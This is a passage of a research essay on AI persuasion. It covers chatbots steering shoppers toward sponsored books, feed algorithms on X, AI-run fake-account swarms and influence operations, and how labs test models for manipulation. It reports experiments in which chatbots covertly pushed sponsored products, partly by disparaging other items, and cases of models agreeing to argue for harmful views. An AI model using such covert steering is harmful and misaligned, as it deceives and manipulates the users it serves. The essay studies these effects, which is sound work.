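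Google shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. In October 2026 it extended them to ten more countries, including India and Canada, with a promise of clear labels, and in the United States it began placing ads in answers to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). A format that Google tested in September looks like the ordinary text of an answer, except for the word "Sponsored" above it (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*). *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes a single answer with four sponsored placements. Google is now preparing ads for its Gemini chatbot app, according to *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026).

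In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that users rarely dismissed them. Neither result shows that people recognise the ads, because someone who mistakes an ad for part of the answer has no reason to dismiss it or to trust ChatGPT less.

### The bookshop experiment

Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro tested what happens when a chatbot promotes products in its answers. In two preregistered experiments in January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly assigned sponsored status to a fifth of the books each person saw.

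Some participants used an ordinary search engine that showed ten books per page, with the two sponsored ones at the top. The others told a chatbot what they liked to read, and it showed them books in rows of five, with the sponsored one first. The chatbot ran on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Salvi and colleagues found no reliable differences among the five.

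Participants who used the chatbot were in one of four groups. In the placement group, the chatbot described every book neutrally, using the catalogue's text. In the persuasion group, it had instructions to talk people into choosing sponsored books. A third group got the same persuasion, but the researchers warned them beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and each of those products had a "Sponsored" label beside it. In the fourth group, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

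| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these books were on average no better or worse than the rest. Without any promotion, about 20 percent of people would have chosen one of them, no matter how carefully they compared the books.

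### Position and wording

Putting sponsored books at the top of the search results made no reliable difference. Putting them first in the chatbot's rows raised the share of people who chose one to 26.8 percent. That is reliably above 20 percent, but not reliably above the share with search.

The persuasion group saw the same layout as the placement group, so the further rise of 34.4 points must come from what the chatbot wrote. Its wording had about five times the effect of putting a book first.

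In this experiment, the placement group is the closest example of influence without reasons, because the chatbot didn't argue for the sponsored books in particular. Position had a smaller effect than persuasion, but a rise from 20 to 26.8 percent would still mean a third more sales for the sponsored books, and hardly anyone in the group identified which books the chatbot was promoting. A shop could apply such a change to every customer. Position might also matter more in ordinary shopping, where people in a hurry may never look past the first few products.

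### How people detected the promotion

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who had were asked to name the books they thought the system had favoured. Their score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, so someone who named one sponsored book and overlooked three others scored 100 percent. People who reported no bias scored zero.

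The averages therefore combine how many people suspected something with how often their suspicions were right. In the persuasion group, 22.3 percent reported bias, and 80.1 percent of the books they named were sponsored:

0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

With concealed persuasion, only 14.6 percent of people reported bias, but they were correct on 68 percent of the books they named.

Only 24.4 percent of the books people named in the search placement group were sponsored, and 37.6 percent in the chat placement group. Dividing each group's detection score by its percentage implies that 10 to 12 percent of people reported bias. Concealed persuasion therefore led only slightly more people to report bias than when the chatbot described every book neutrally.

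The 35.1 percent score in the labelled group comes from a question about bias, so it does not measure how many people missed the labels. A shopper who sees "Sponsored" beside a book may regard its promotion as normal advertising rather than bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people registered the labels but did not take them into account when they judged the chatbot's advice.

### "Sponsored" labels

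The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels. This difference was not statistically significant. Its 95 percent confidence interval, adjusted for multiple comparisons, runs from a 15.2-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase, so the warning and labels could have a substantial benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm.

The comparison is also weakened by a lack of random assignment between the two groups. The unlabelled persuasion group took part in an experiment in January, and the labelled group in a separate one in February. The researchers recruited both groups in the same way and the timing probably made little difference, but it could account for a few points.

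Taken at face value, the warning and labels removed 5.7 of the 41.2 points by which persuasion exceeded chance, or about 14 percent. The warning that Orchinik and Rand gave people before a political conversation reduced persuasion by 48 percent. One plausible reason for the difference is that voters who learn that a chatbot is one-sided can rely on their own opinions, while people choosing among unfamiliar novels have few opinions to rely on. A sponsored novel may also still be a good one. The chatbots in the labelled group sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, too.

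These labels marked books that the chatbot itself was recommending, whereas ordinary ChatGPT ads appear in a separate box. Those ads are closer to what the placement groups saw, and promotion had little effect in those groups. So this experiment gives only modest grounds for concern about them, if OpenAI keeps its promise that ads will not influence answers. If a company broke such a promise, a "Sponsored" label would probably not protect users much. A Sponsored Agent is more like the chatbot in the experiment, though users have to click an ad to start talking to it.

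Outsiders checking the promise would need to compare how an assistant describes products when their makers advertise and when they don't. Recording only which products the assistant listed first would miss most of the influence that Salvi and colleagues found.

### How the chatbots steered people

To identify the chatbots' strategies, the researchers read samples of the conversations and defined eleven, six that promote a book and five that disparage it. Three language models then coded every description for these strategies, and a strategy counted as present only if all three agreed.

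In the persuasion group, superlatives or emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. The difference was 43 points for plausible but unverifiable claims about a book's reception and 33 points for appeals to its popularity. Claims that contradicted the catalogue were rare, with a difference of 3 points.

The chatbots also made the other books sound worse. The table shows how descriptions of sponsored books differed from the rest, with and without the instruction to conceal the persuasion. Negative numbers mean the feature was less common for sponsored books.

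| Feature of the description | Persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links the book to the shopper's tastes (percentage points) | +65 | +33 |
| Adds caveats or warnings (percentage points) | −55 | −38 |
| Is flat and perfunctory (percentage points) | −42 | −8 |
| Length (words) | +67 | +29 |

Presenting unsponsored books unfavorably predicted shoppers' choices better than praising sponsored ones did. Chatbots that cautioned shoppers only about unsponsored books had a success rate 20.9 percentage points higher than those that treated all books alike in this respect. The corresponding difference was 18.9 points for describing unsponsored books flatly and 11.8 points for linking sponsored books to the shopper's tastes. Superlatives showed no reliable association with success, perhaps because nearly every conversation contained them. These are all correlations, because the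 chatbots chose their strategies in response to each shopper, and easily persuaded shoppers may have prompted different replies.

Concealment reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by a third, from 61.2 to 40.7 percent. The effect above the 20 percent expected by chance fell by half, from 41.2 percentage points to 20.7. The 61.2 and 40.7 percent figures come from separate experiments, but the concealed group was also 14.8 points below the labelled group in the same experiment.

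Concealment seems to have reduced persuasion mainly because chatbots trying to hide their aim treated the books more evenly. When Salvi and colleagues adjusted for the eleven strategies, the gap between persuasion and concealed persuasion shrank from 20.5 points to 8.8. When they also adjusted for length and style, it shrank to 1.7. The covert chatbot that argued about basic income faced a similar trade-off between influence and staying unnoticed.

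Descriptions of sponsored books were more confident and less analytical than those of other books. In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, by contrast, chatbots that supplied more facts persuaded people more. The difference suggests that peripheral cues explain some of the persuasion by the shopping chatbot, but not all of it. The prediction that someone will enjoy a novel because she enjoyed a similar one is also a reason to choose it, and a fairly good one if the two books really are similar.

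### The one-dollar offer

After participants chose a book, the researchers offered them one dollar in its place. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3 to 38.7 percent across groups, with no reliable differences. If the chatbot had merely pressured people into picking books they did not want, the persuaded groups should have taken the dollar more often.

Persuaded shoppers valued their books about as much as other participants did, but no group valued them highly. More than 60 percent of people in every group gave up the book for a dollar, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. In a pilot, almost everyone took the money when the offer was two dollars. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, which is a generous reading of these results. Chatbot users were more satisfied with the experience than search engine users, but they were no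 more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let people choose between the book and the dollar again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points in the chat placement group, and by 1.2 points in the search group, where the drop is not statistically reliable. In the persuasion groups, about an eighth of the people who had kept the book switched, so most stood by their choice.

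The drop was just as large in the labelled group, whose members already knew the chatbot was promoting certain books. This suggests that people were reacting partly to the explanation, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation. Some may have given up the book because they resented the manipulation, or because they felt they should give it up.

### Choosing a book and changing a political view

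The chatbots shifted book choices much more than political chatbots have shifted votes. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, for example, talking with a pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people choosing Harris by 2.1 percentage points. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of decision rather than the chatbots' skill.

Someone who likes five unfamiliar novels about equally needs only a slight push to choose one of them. Persuasion raised the chance of choosing a sponsored book from 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) to 61.2 percent (about 1.6 to 1), a 6.3-fold increase in the odds. If a committed voter has a 1 percent chance of supporting the other party, the same increase in the odds raises that chance only to about 6 percent. A political chatbot is also unlikely to raise the odds that much, because voters often know arguments for their own side and may see their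 party as part of who they are, while few people have arguments ready against a novel they have never heard of.

The shoppers also depended on the chatbot for information. The researchers asked them not to look the books up online, so they could not check its claims against reviews. They chose a book during a session that typically lasted 11 minutes, whereas the influence of a political message usually has to persist until election day.

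Success was also easy to achieve because any sponsored book counted. A chatbot could look for one that suited the shopper, whereas a publisher pays to sell its own book and a campaign needs votes for its own candidate. On the other hand, Salvi and colleagues point out that real advertisers would match products to the people most likely to want them, which could make persuasion more effective than with books picked at random.

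These results are therefore a poor guide to how far a chatbot could move opinions on abortion or a presidential race. They may apply better to a voter filling in a ballot at home who asks a chatbot about two unfamiliar candidates for county judge, since she will decide within minutes and may not consult anything else. Even so, she may take more care over a judge than over a free novel that most participants were willing to give up for a dollar.

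## Social media feeds and AI-run accounts

Social media platforms use machine-learning systems called feed algorithms to choose which posts each person sees and in what order. Many users come across political posts between jokes, sports clips and friends' photographs, so adjusting the ranking changes what they see in passing. Language models can also run accounts that pose as people, which can make an opinion look more popular than it is.

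### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they did not follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They recruited active American users that summer, randomly assigned each of them to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Afterwards, 4,965 participants answered questions about politics.

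Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The table compares each of these groups with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. For the four opinion measures, positive numbers mean more conservative or pro-Kremlin answers.

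| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress (percentage points) | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (percentage points) | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively (percentage points) | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| All policy and news opinions combined (SD) | +0.12 | +0.02 |
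| Party allegiance and hostility between parties (SD) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions on issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, but people did not change parties or come to dislike the other party more. The estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.7 to 8.7 points for the shift in priorities and 0.04 to 0.21 SD for the combined measure. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, though the sample was too small to establish this.

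The combined shift of 0.12 SD is about three and a half times the shift the covert chatbot produced in eight weeks. One likely reason is that participants had more encounters with political content in their feeds, where about half the posts were political, whereas the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income.

The effect on the whole population also depends on X's reach. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) quotes the researcher Belén Laspra, who cites a Pew estimate that about 21 percent of American adults use X. If 76 percent of those users use the algorithmic feed, and it has moved each person who uses it by 0.12 SD, the average shift across all American adults is 0.21 × 0.76 × 0.12, or about 0.019 SD. The true figure is probably lower, because the experiment admitted only people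 who used X at least several times a month.

### Why switching it off did not move opinions back

The difference between the two columns is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison for switching the algorithm off involved 3,759 people, about three times as many as the comparison for switching it on. Its margin of error was about 0.04 SD, so a shift of 0.12 SD back to the left would have been easy to detect.

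Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm changes which accounts people follow. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see on the algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithmic feed had about 20 percent more conservative posts, about 3 percent more liberal posts and 27 percent more posts from political activists, but 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations. Afterwards, 11.7 percent of people who had switched the algorithm on followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0 percent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

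Anyone who follows an activist keeps seeing that activist's posts after returning to the chronological feed. The researchers checked participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm had about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who weren't, though this result comes from a small sample.

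If this explanation is right, incidental exposure can lead to exposure that people choose. For example, a user looking for football news might come across an activist's post and follow the account. This would raise *s* in the product *r* × *d* × *s*, because the user would keep receiving new messages from the same side.

But following can hardly be the whole explanation. The gap in the share of people who followed any conservative account was only 3.7 percentage points, although people who already followed some may have added more. Opinions may also last for seven weeks without any new posts to support them. And the experiment switched the algorithm on and off for different people. Those who lost it had mostly been using the default, while those who gained it had earlier chosen to avoid it. The researchers adjusted for differences in age and education between the two groups, but they could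 not measure how readily people react to what they see, which may also have differed.

The experiment does not show that X built its algorithm to persuade anyone. Posts on the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 on the chronological feed, which suggests that the system favours posts that get a reaction. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the political shift may be a by-product of ranking for engagement. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company. The experiment therefore provides evidence about low attention but little about hidden intent, and even the low attention is uncertain because around 70 percent of participants said they used X for serious news.

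### Meta's experiments in 2020

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no reliable political effects. Meta, which owns both platforms, ran them with outside academics during the 2020 presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some users a chronological feed for three months. Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that these users spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw over two thirds more material from untrustworthy sources than users with the algorithmic feed, but only about half as much uncivil material. The two groups did not differ reliably in political polarisation, knowledge of the news or participation in politics.

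In other experiments in the project, removing posts that friends and groups had shared from elsewhere also did not detectably change political attitudes. Cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues reconcile these results with their own by noting that Meta's chronological-feed experiment only switched an algorithm off, which changed nothing on X either. If years of algorithmic feeds had already shaped which accounts, pages and groups people followed, three months without the algorithm might not undo the effect. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who disclosed internal documents, made a related objection when the results came out, telling Stars and Stripes (2023) that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would also fill a chronological feed.

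The choice of questions may matter as much as whether the algorithm was switched on or off. Meta's researchers concentrated on polarisation, and hostility between the parties did not change on X either, even when the algorithm was switched on. Opinions about particular policies and events did change there. The timing also differed, and people are probably harder to influence in the last weeks of a presidential campaign than in the summer of the year before an election. Neil Malhotra, one of the Meta researchers, stresses in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that the results cover only the algorithms of autumn 2020, and that showing people more of some content could have a stronger effect than showing them less.

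A more targeted change in ranking has even affected hostility between parties. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment with 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. Researchers re-ranked posts that expressed contempt for the other party or for democracy, which changed how participants felt about the other party. So a platform that wanted to influence such feelings could have a larger effect than X's ordinary algorithm had in 2023.

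### The number of people who seem to agree

A post's apparent popularity influences readers, as does its position in the feed. A reader can see from likes, reposts and friendly replies that other people agree with a post before she has thought about its reasons. This peripheral cue takes little effort to notice, so it suits people who are scrolling. Ranking by engagement strengthens the cue by filling the feed with posts that have many likes and reposts.

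A unanimous group can strongly influence people even when it is plainly wrong. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) recounts Solomon Asch's experiment, in which everyone in a group except the participant gave the same wrong answer to an easy visual question. Participants went along with that answer in 37 percent of trials on average.

Relying on agreement is often sensible, but only if the people who agree made up their minds separately. Suppose that people are right 60 percent of the time about whether a carbon tax raised unemployment in some country, and that a reader with no view of her own sees five accounts give the same answer. If five people run the accounts and judged independently, the odds that they are right are (0.6 ÷ 0.4)⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88 percent. If one person runs all five, the probability is still 60 percent, and lower if that person wants to mislead her.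 She cannot tell from the feed alone whether the accounts belong to five people or one.

Fake accounts have exploited this for years. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that AI will make the deception much more convincing. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts repeated the same text on a fixed schedule, and platforms caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. A swarm could post at irregular hours and use the slang of each community it joined.

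Schroeder and colleagues call the result "synthetic consensus". A swarm might introduce the same claim among gun owners, nurses and students, and its accounts might like one another's posts, so that people who usually disagree seem to have reached the same view independently. The agents could also test thousands of versions of the claim and spread the ones that drew the best response.

The article warns of harms but does not measure them. Its 22 authors say the harms would depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts, and they mention opposing forces, such as growing scepticism about unverified content. That scepticism could weaken the mechanism. If readers come to assume that many accounts are fake, they will no longer infer much about public opinion from a large number of agreeable replies, though they may also distrust real people.

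### Experiments with AI groups and AI-run accounts

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) reports that, in the laboratory, groups of three or five AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, and that some participants wanted to belong to the group.

 

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people into group chats with three AI agents and varied how far the agents agreed with one another. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to 50 before the chat and after each of four rounds. Some faced three agents that opposed them throughout. Others had one opponent and two supporters, and in a third group the supporters changed sides one after the other.

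On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and most when the agents unanimously opposed them. These changes were 0.68 to 1.06 SD larger than when the agents changed sides gradually. The changes were smaller and less consistent on questions of value, such as which policy people preferred, and many political disagreements are about values.

These figures count movement in either direction, and the difference in net direction was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.052). Three opponents can also supply more arguments than one, so the experiment does not separate the effect of agreement from the effect of the arguments themselves. Some participants who found the agents repetitive or scripted suspected coordinated pressure and became more certain of their original view.

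An AI-run account can also change whom people listen to. In an experiment reported in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), researchers added an account to networks of human participants, where it promoted accurate beliefs. People who followed it tended to move closer to the truth, and participants also tended to follow humans who shared its views. Gauthier and colleagues found a similar pattern on X. Hiding that the account was a bot does not seem to have been essential, since 51 percent of people in the networks with the account said they had dealt with a bot, compared with 22 percent in the control group.

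Two experiments took place on Reddit, a discussion site, among people using it as usual. Future Humanism describes one in which University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI accounts to answer 1,061 posts in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts reportedly persuaded people three to six times as often as human commenters did, and no user suspected an AI. But these users had asked for arguments, and they paid close attention to replies that gave plenty of reasons.

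Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested whether symbolic awards made Reddit users more active. They gave the awards from an account that either looked human or announced itself as a bot, and compared recipients with users who got nothing, for 2,442 observations in all. The awards did not increase activity, and those from the bot that claimed to have picked a winner by lottery may have reduced it. The experiment measured activity rather than opinions, and Oda and colleagues caution that accounts that imitate human conversation could have more influence.

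None of these experiments measured how people's political views changed after they saw many AI-written posts in an ordinary feed, which is the case Schroeder and colleagues worry about most.

### Influence operations so far

Real operations have mostly struggled to find an audience. OpenAI publishes reports on groups that use its models for covert propaganda, and it has rated their impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content that stays within one community on one platform) to 6 (content that prompts a government response or a call for violence). Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the company's first report scored above 2. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because no one else was replying.

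The methods have since become more varied. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian operation built around a supposed research platform and an Iranian one that planted articles and posted comments in bulk. According to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the operations used invented journalists and a sham think tank. An article under a journalist's name may persuade readers who would ignore an anonymous account, because the byline suggests expertise.

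Operators have also begun to let AI agents run accounts. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) relays a New York Times report that groups linked to Iran, China and Israel used AI agents to create accounts, post and coordinate with limited human input. This comes close to the definition of a swarm, but automation alone does not show that anyone was persuaded. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, similarly writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question.

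Influence operations can target people who are reading about something else, as did a campaign that the security company Alethea exposed before the US midterm elections. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) attributes the campaign to Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation. Between 7 and 9 October, more than 50 invented Israeli and French citizens posted on X. Over 1,000 other fake accounts then inserted those posts into popular conversations under posts from politicians, news outlets and sports accounts, an estimated 150,000 times. About 38,000 of these insertions were still visible on 10 October, after X had suspended many of the accounts.

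Alethea found that individual posts drew little authentic engagement. But the network was crude by the standards of Schroeder and colleagues. Each fake account was about a month old and posted once, so none could build trust or join a community. Its low engagement is therefore a poor guide to what a more sophisticated swarm could do.

Domestic interests use fake accounts too. Tadepalli cites an investigation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which found hundreds of sockpuppets (accounts with invented owners) opposing export controls and arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. He doubts that a post from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind on the subject. That is a reasonable guess about a single post, but the accounts could also have persuaded people by making the position look common. Nobody appears to have measured this effect.

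### What engagement can show

Engagement is a poor measure of influence on people who only scroll past, yet much of the case that these operations have little effect rests on how few people liked, shared or answered their posts. Iyer describes how one of the Meta studies separated people who could have seen a post, people who did see it and people who reacted to it. Likes and replies count only the last group. In the X experiment, 66 percent of participants used the platform every day, but only 27 percent posted every day. Lawn signs, which people also see without responding, seem to have won a few votes.

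Low engagement is still some evidence of low reach, because algorithms promote posts that get reactions. Half the posts on X's algorithmic feed had at least 933 likes, and three quarters had at least 174, so a post that everyone ignores will seldom appear there. Doppelgänger got around this by placing its posts under accounts that already had large audiences, so its like counts are weaker evidence of how many people saw its posts.

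Evidence about exposure is more useful, and it also points to small effects. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of the 2016 Russian campaign on Twitter, which found that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They see this as a limit of manually run operations that AI could remove. AI would certainly make it cheaper to reach the other 99 percent, but whether it would make a post seen in passing more persuasive is less clear.

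In the Meta project, researchers tested the effect of legitimate messages by removing political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing the advertisements, whether or not users would have clicked on them, had no detectable effect on users' knowledge, turnout or opinion of the candidates. But most presidential advertisements went to the candidate's own supporters, and both candidates were already well known. Fake accounts that pushed an unfamiliar claim at undecided people might have more effect.

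Researchers could test how AI-run accounts affect opinion without a platform's permission. Researchers have already used a browser extension to re-rank hostile posts on X, and a similar tool could hide a known network's posts from randomly chosen users. Comparing their opinions with those of users who still saw the posts would measure the posts' effect, including on people who scrolled past without clicking.

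## How developers and public institutes test for manipulation

AI companies test their most capable models before release for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping build a weapon or break into a computer network. Some companies now test for manipulation as well. In most of these tests, researchers either assign people to talk with a model and measure how much their views change, or send the model prompts and examine its replies without human participants. Hardly any tests follow people using an AI product for their own purposes, which is when incidental exposure occurs.

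### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind defines "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It introduced one for manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough that additional harm on a severe scale can reasonably be expected. The company calls the threshold exploratory. In April 2026 it added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for some other risks, to catch less extreme dangers sooner, but it did not add one for manipulation.

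The word "substantially" fits a chatbot that has a large effect on each user. A tool that moved a hundred million people by 0.03 standard deviations each might not qualify, although one could argue that it does, given the reference to the scale of harm.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold to Gemini 3 Pro. The company recruited 610 people in Britain through Prolific, an online panel of paid volunteers. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that was told to win them over to a set position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not reliably more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was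 not close to the threshold.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds or chose between two food supplements. They then either read cards that favoured one side or exchanged at least five messages with a chatbot that had a hidden goal. Afterwards they stated their view again and could back it with part of their bonus payment.

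The chatbot had the most influence on investments and the least on supplements. In the supplement task, a chatbot with a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference that people already held. Results from India differed reliably from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in Britain is weak evidence about users elsewhere.

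Participants in the investment and supplement tasks thought they were trying out a new AI product, so these tests come closer than most to stealth persuasion. But the participants gave their full attention to the subject on which the chatbot was slanted, as people did in the social media pilot by Velez and colleagues.

Comparing the chatbot with one-sided cards also means these tests measure only what a conversation adds to reading. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a short message from GPT-4o had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation with it, so a test with a written baseline would have recorded only the remaining third. Omitting the effect of reading matters more for incidental exposure, because skimming a search summary is much more like reading a card than having a conversation.

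Akbulut and colleagues also had a language model check the chatbot's replies about public policy for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the chatbot was told to use them, and in 8.8 percent when it was given only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ reliably in how much they influenced people's views of the policies. Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less change in belief, though they may not have caused it. Counting manipulative techniques is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people.

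The eight techniques do not include selective emphasis. In the bookshop experiment, one of the strategies most closely associated with success was giving warnings only about unsponsored books. A chatbot that did this politely could score close to zero on the list.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a frontier risk. It was one of four categories tracked in the first version of the company's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for dealing with severe risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes the old definition of a "critical" level, which described content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their interests.

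OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

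Thezvi found the reasoning unconvincing, arguing that persuasion may well need a response from society but that this does not excuse OpenAI. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

Persuasion through incidental exposure could fail the last criterion, because many small shifts that build up over months are not instantaneous, and people can in principle change their minds back. It could fail even if it decided an election, though an election result is hard to undo.

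OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet Californian and European rules. The framework returns to the subject of harmful manipulation, which it lists as one of four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

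That preference is reasonable, since nobody can observe a product's reach or repetition before people use it. But the monitoring OpenAI describes mainly serves to catch misuse and safety incidents. It would not show whether ChatGPT's ordinary answers shift readers' views.

Google DeepMind also classifies manipulation as misuse, and both companies' frameworks contain little about a developer that slants its own product. This happened at xAI in May 2025, when an employee changed Grok's instructions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, but a pre-release test cannot detect an instruction added later.

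Anthropic's best-known test is a 2024 study, *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models*. People rated their agreement with a claim, read an assigned short argument for it by a model or a person, and rated their agreement again. Like tests that use conversations, the study leaves out reach and repetition.

Outside researchers have tested Anthropic's models without human participants. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) asked models to persuade someone of harmful views and recorded whether they tried. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 almost never tried on plainly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. In August 2025, the same test found that leading models, including Claude 4 Opus, almost always tried to persuade on controversial political topics and conspiracy theories. Newer models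 have since replaced all the models named here.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro is more favourable. Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and few of its replies were overtly harmful. The two results may differ because a polite attempt to persuade might not count as overtly harmful. Neither test is very relevant to incidental exposure, since a model that refuses an open request for propaganda may still give a slanted summary of a page.

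### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, mostly runs randomised experiments with people. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) presents the institute's findings from almost 100,000 participants on deception, persuasion and how AI systems encourage people to form relationships with them. Gausen explains that an automated test can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but their effect depends on the reader, their existing views and the context.

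The institute's persuasion research includes the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so its main evidence comes from assigned conversations. Its research on relationships followed people over time. Gausen reports that participants came to seek more companionship from AI while enjoying it less, which a single session could not have revealed. Following people over time could also show whether small political shifts build up.

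The AI Security Institute says there is little evidence so far of anyone using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously on a large scale. Its experiments estimate how a model can affect someone who is talking to it, but not how many people will have such conversations.

### Counting exposure as well as acceptance

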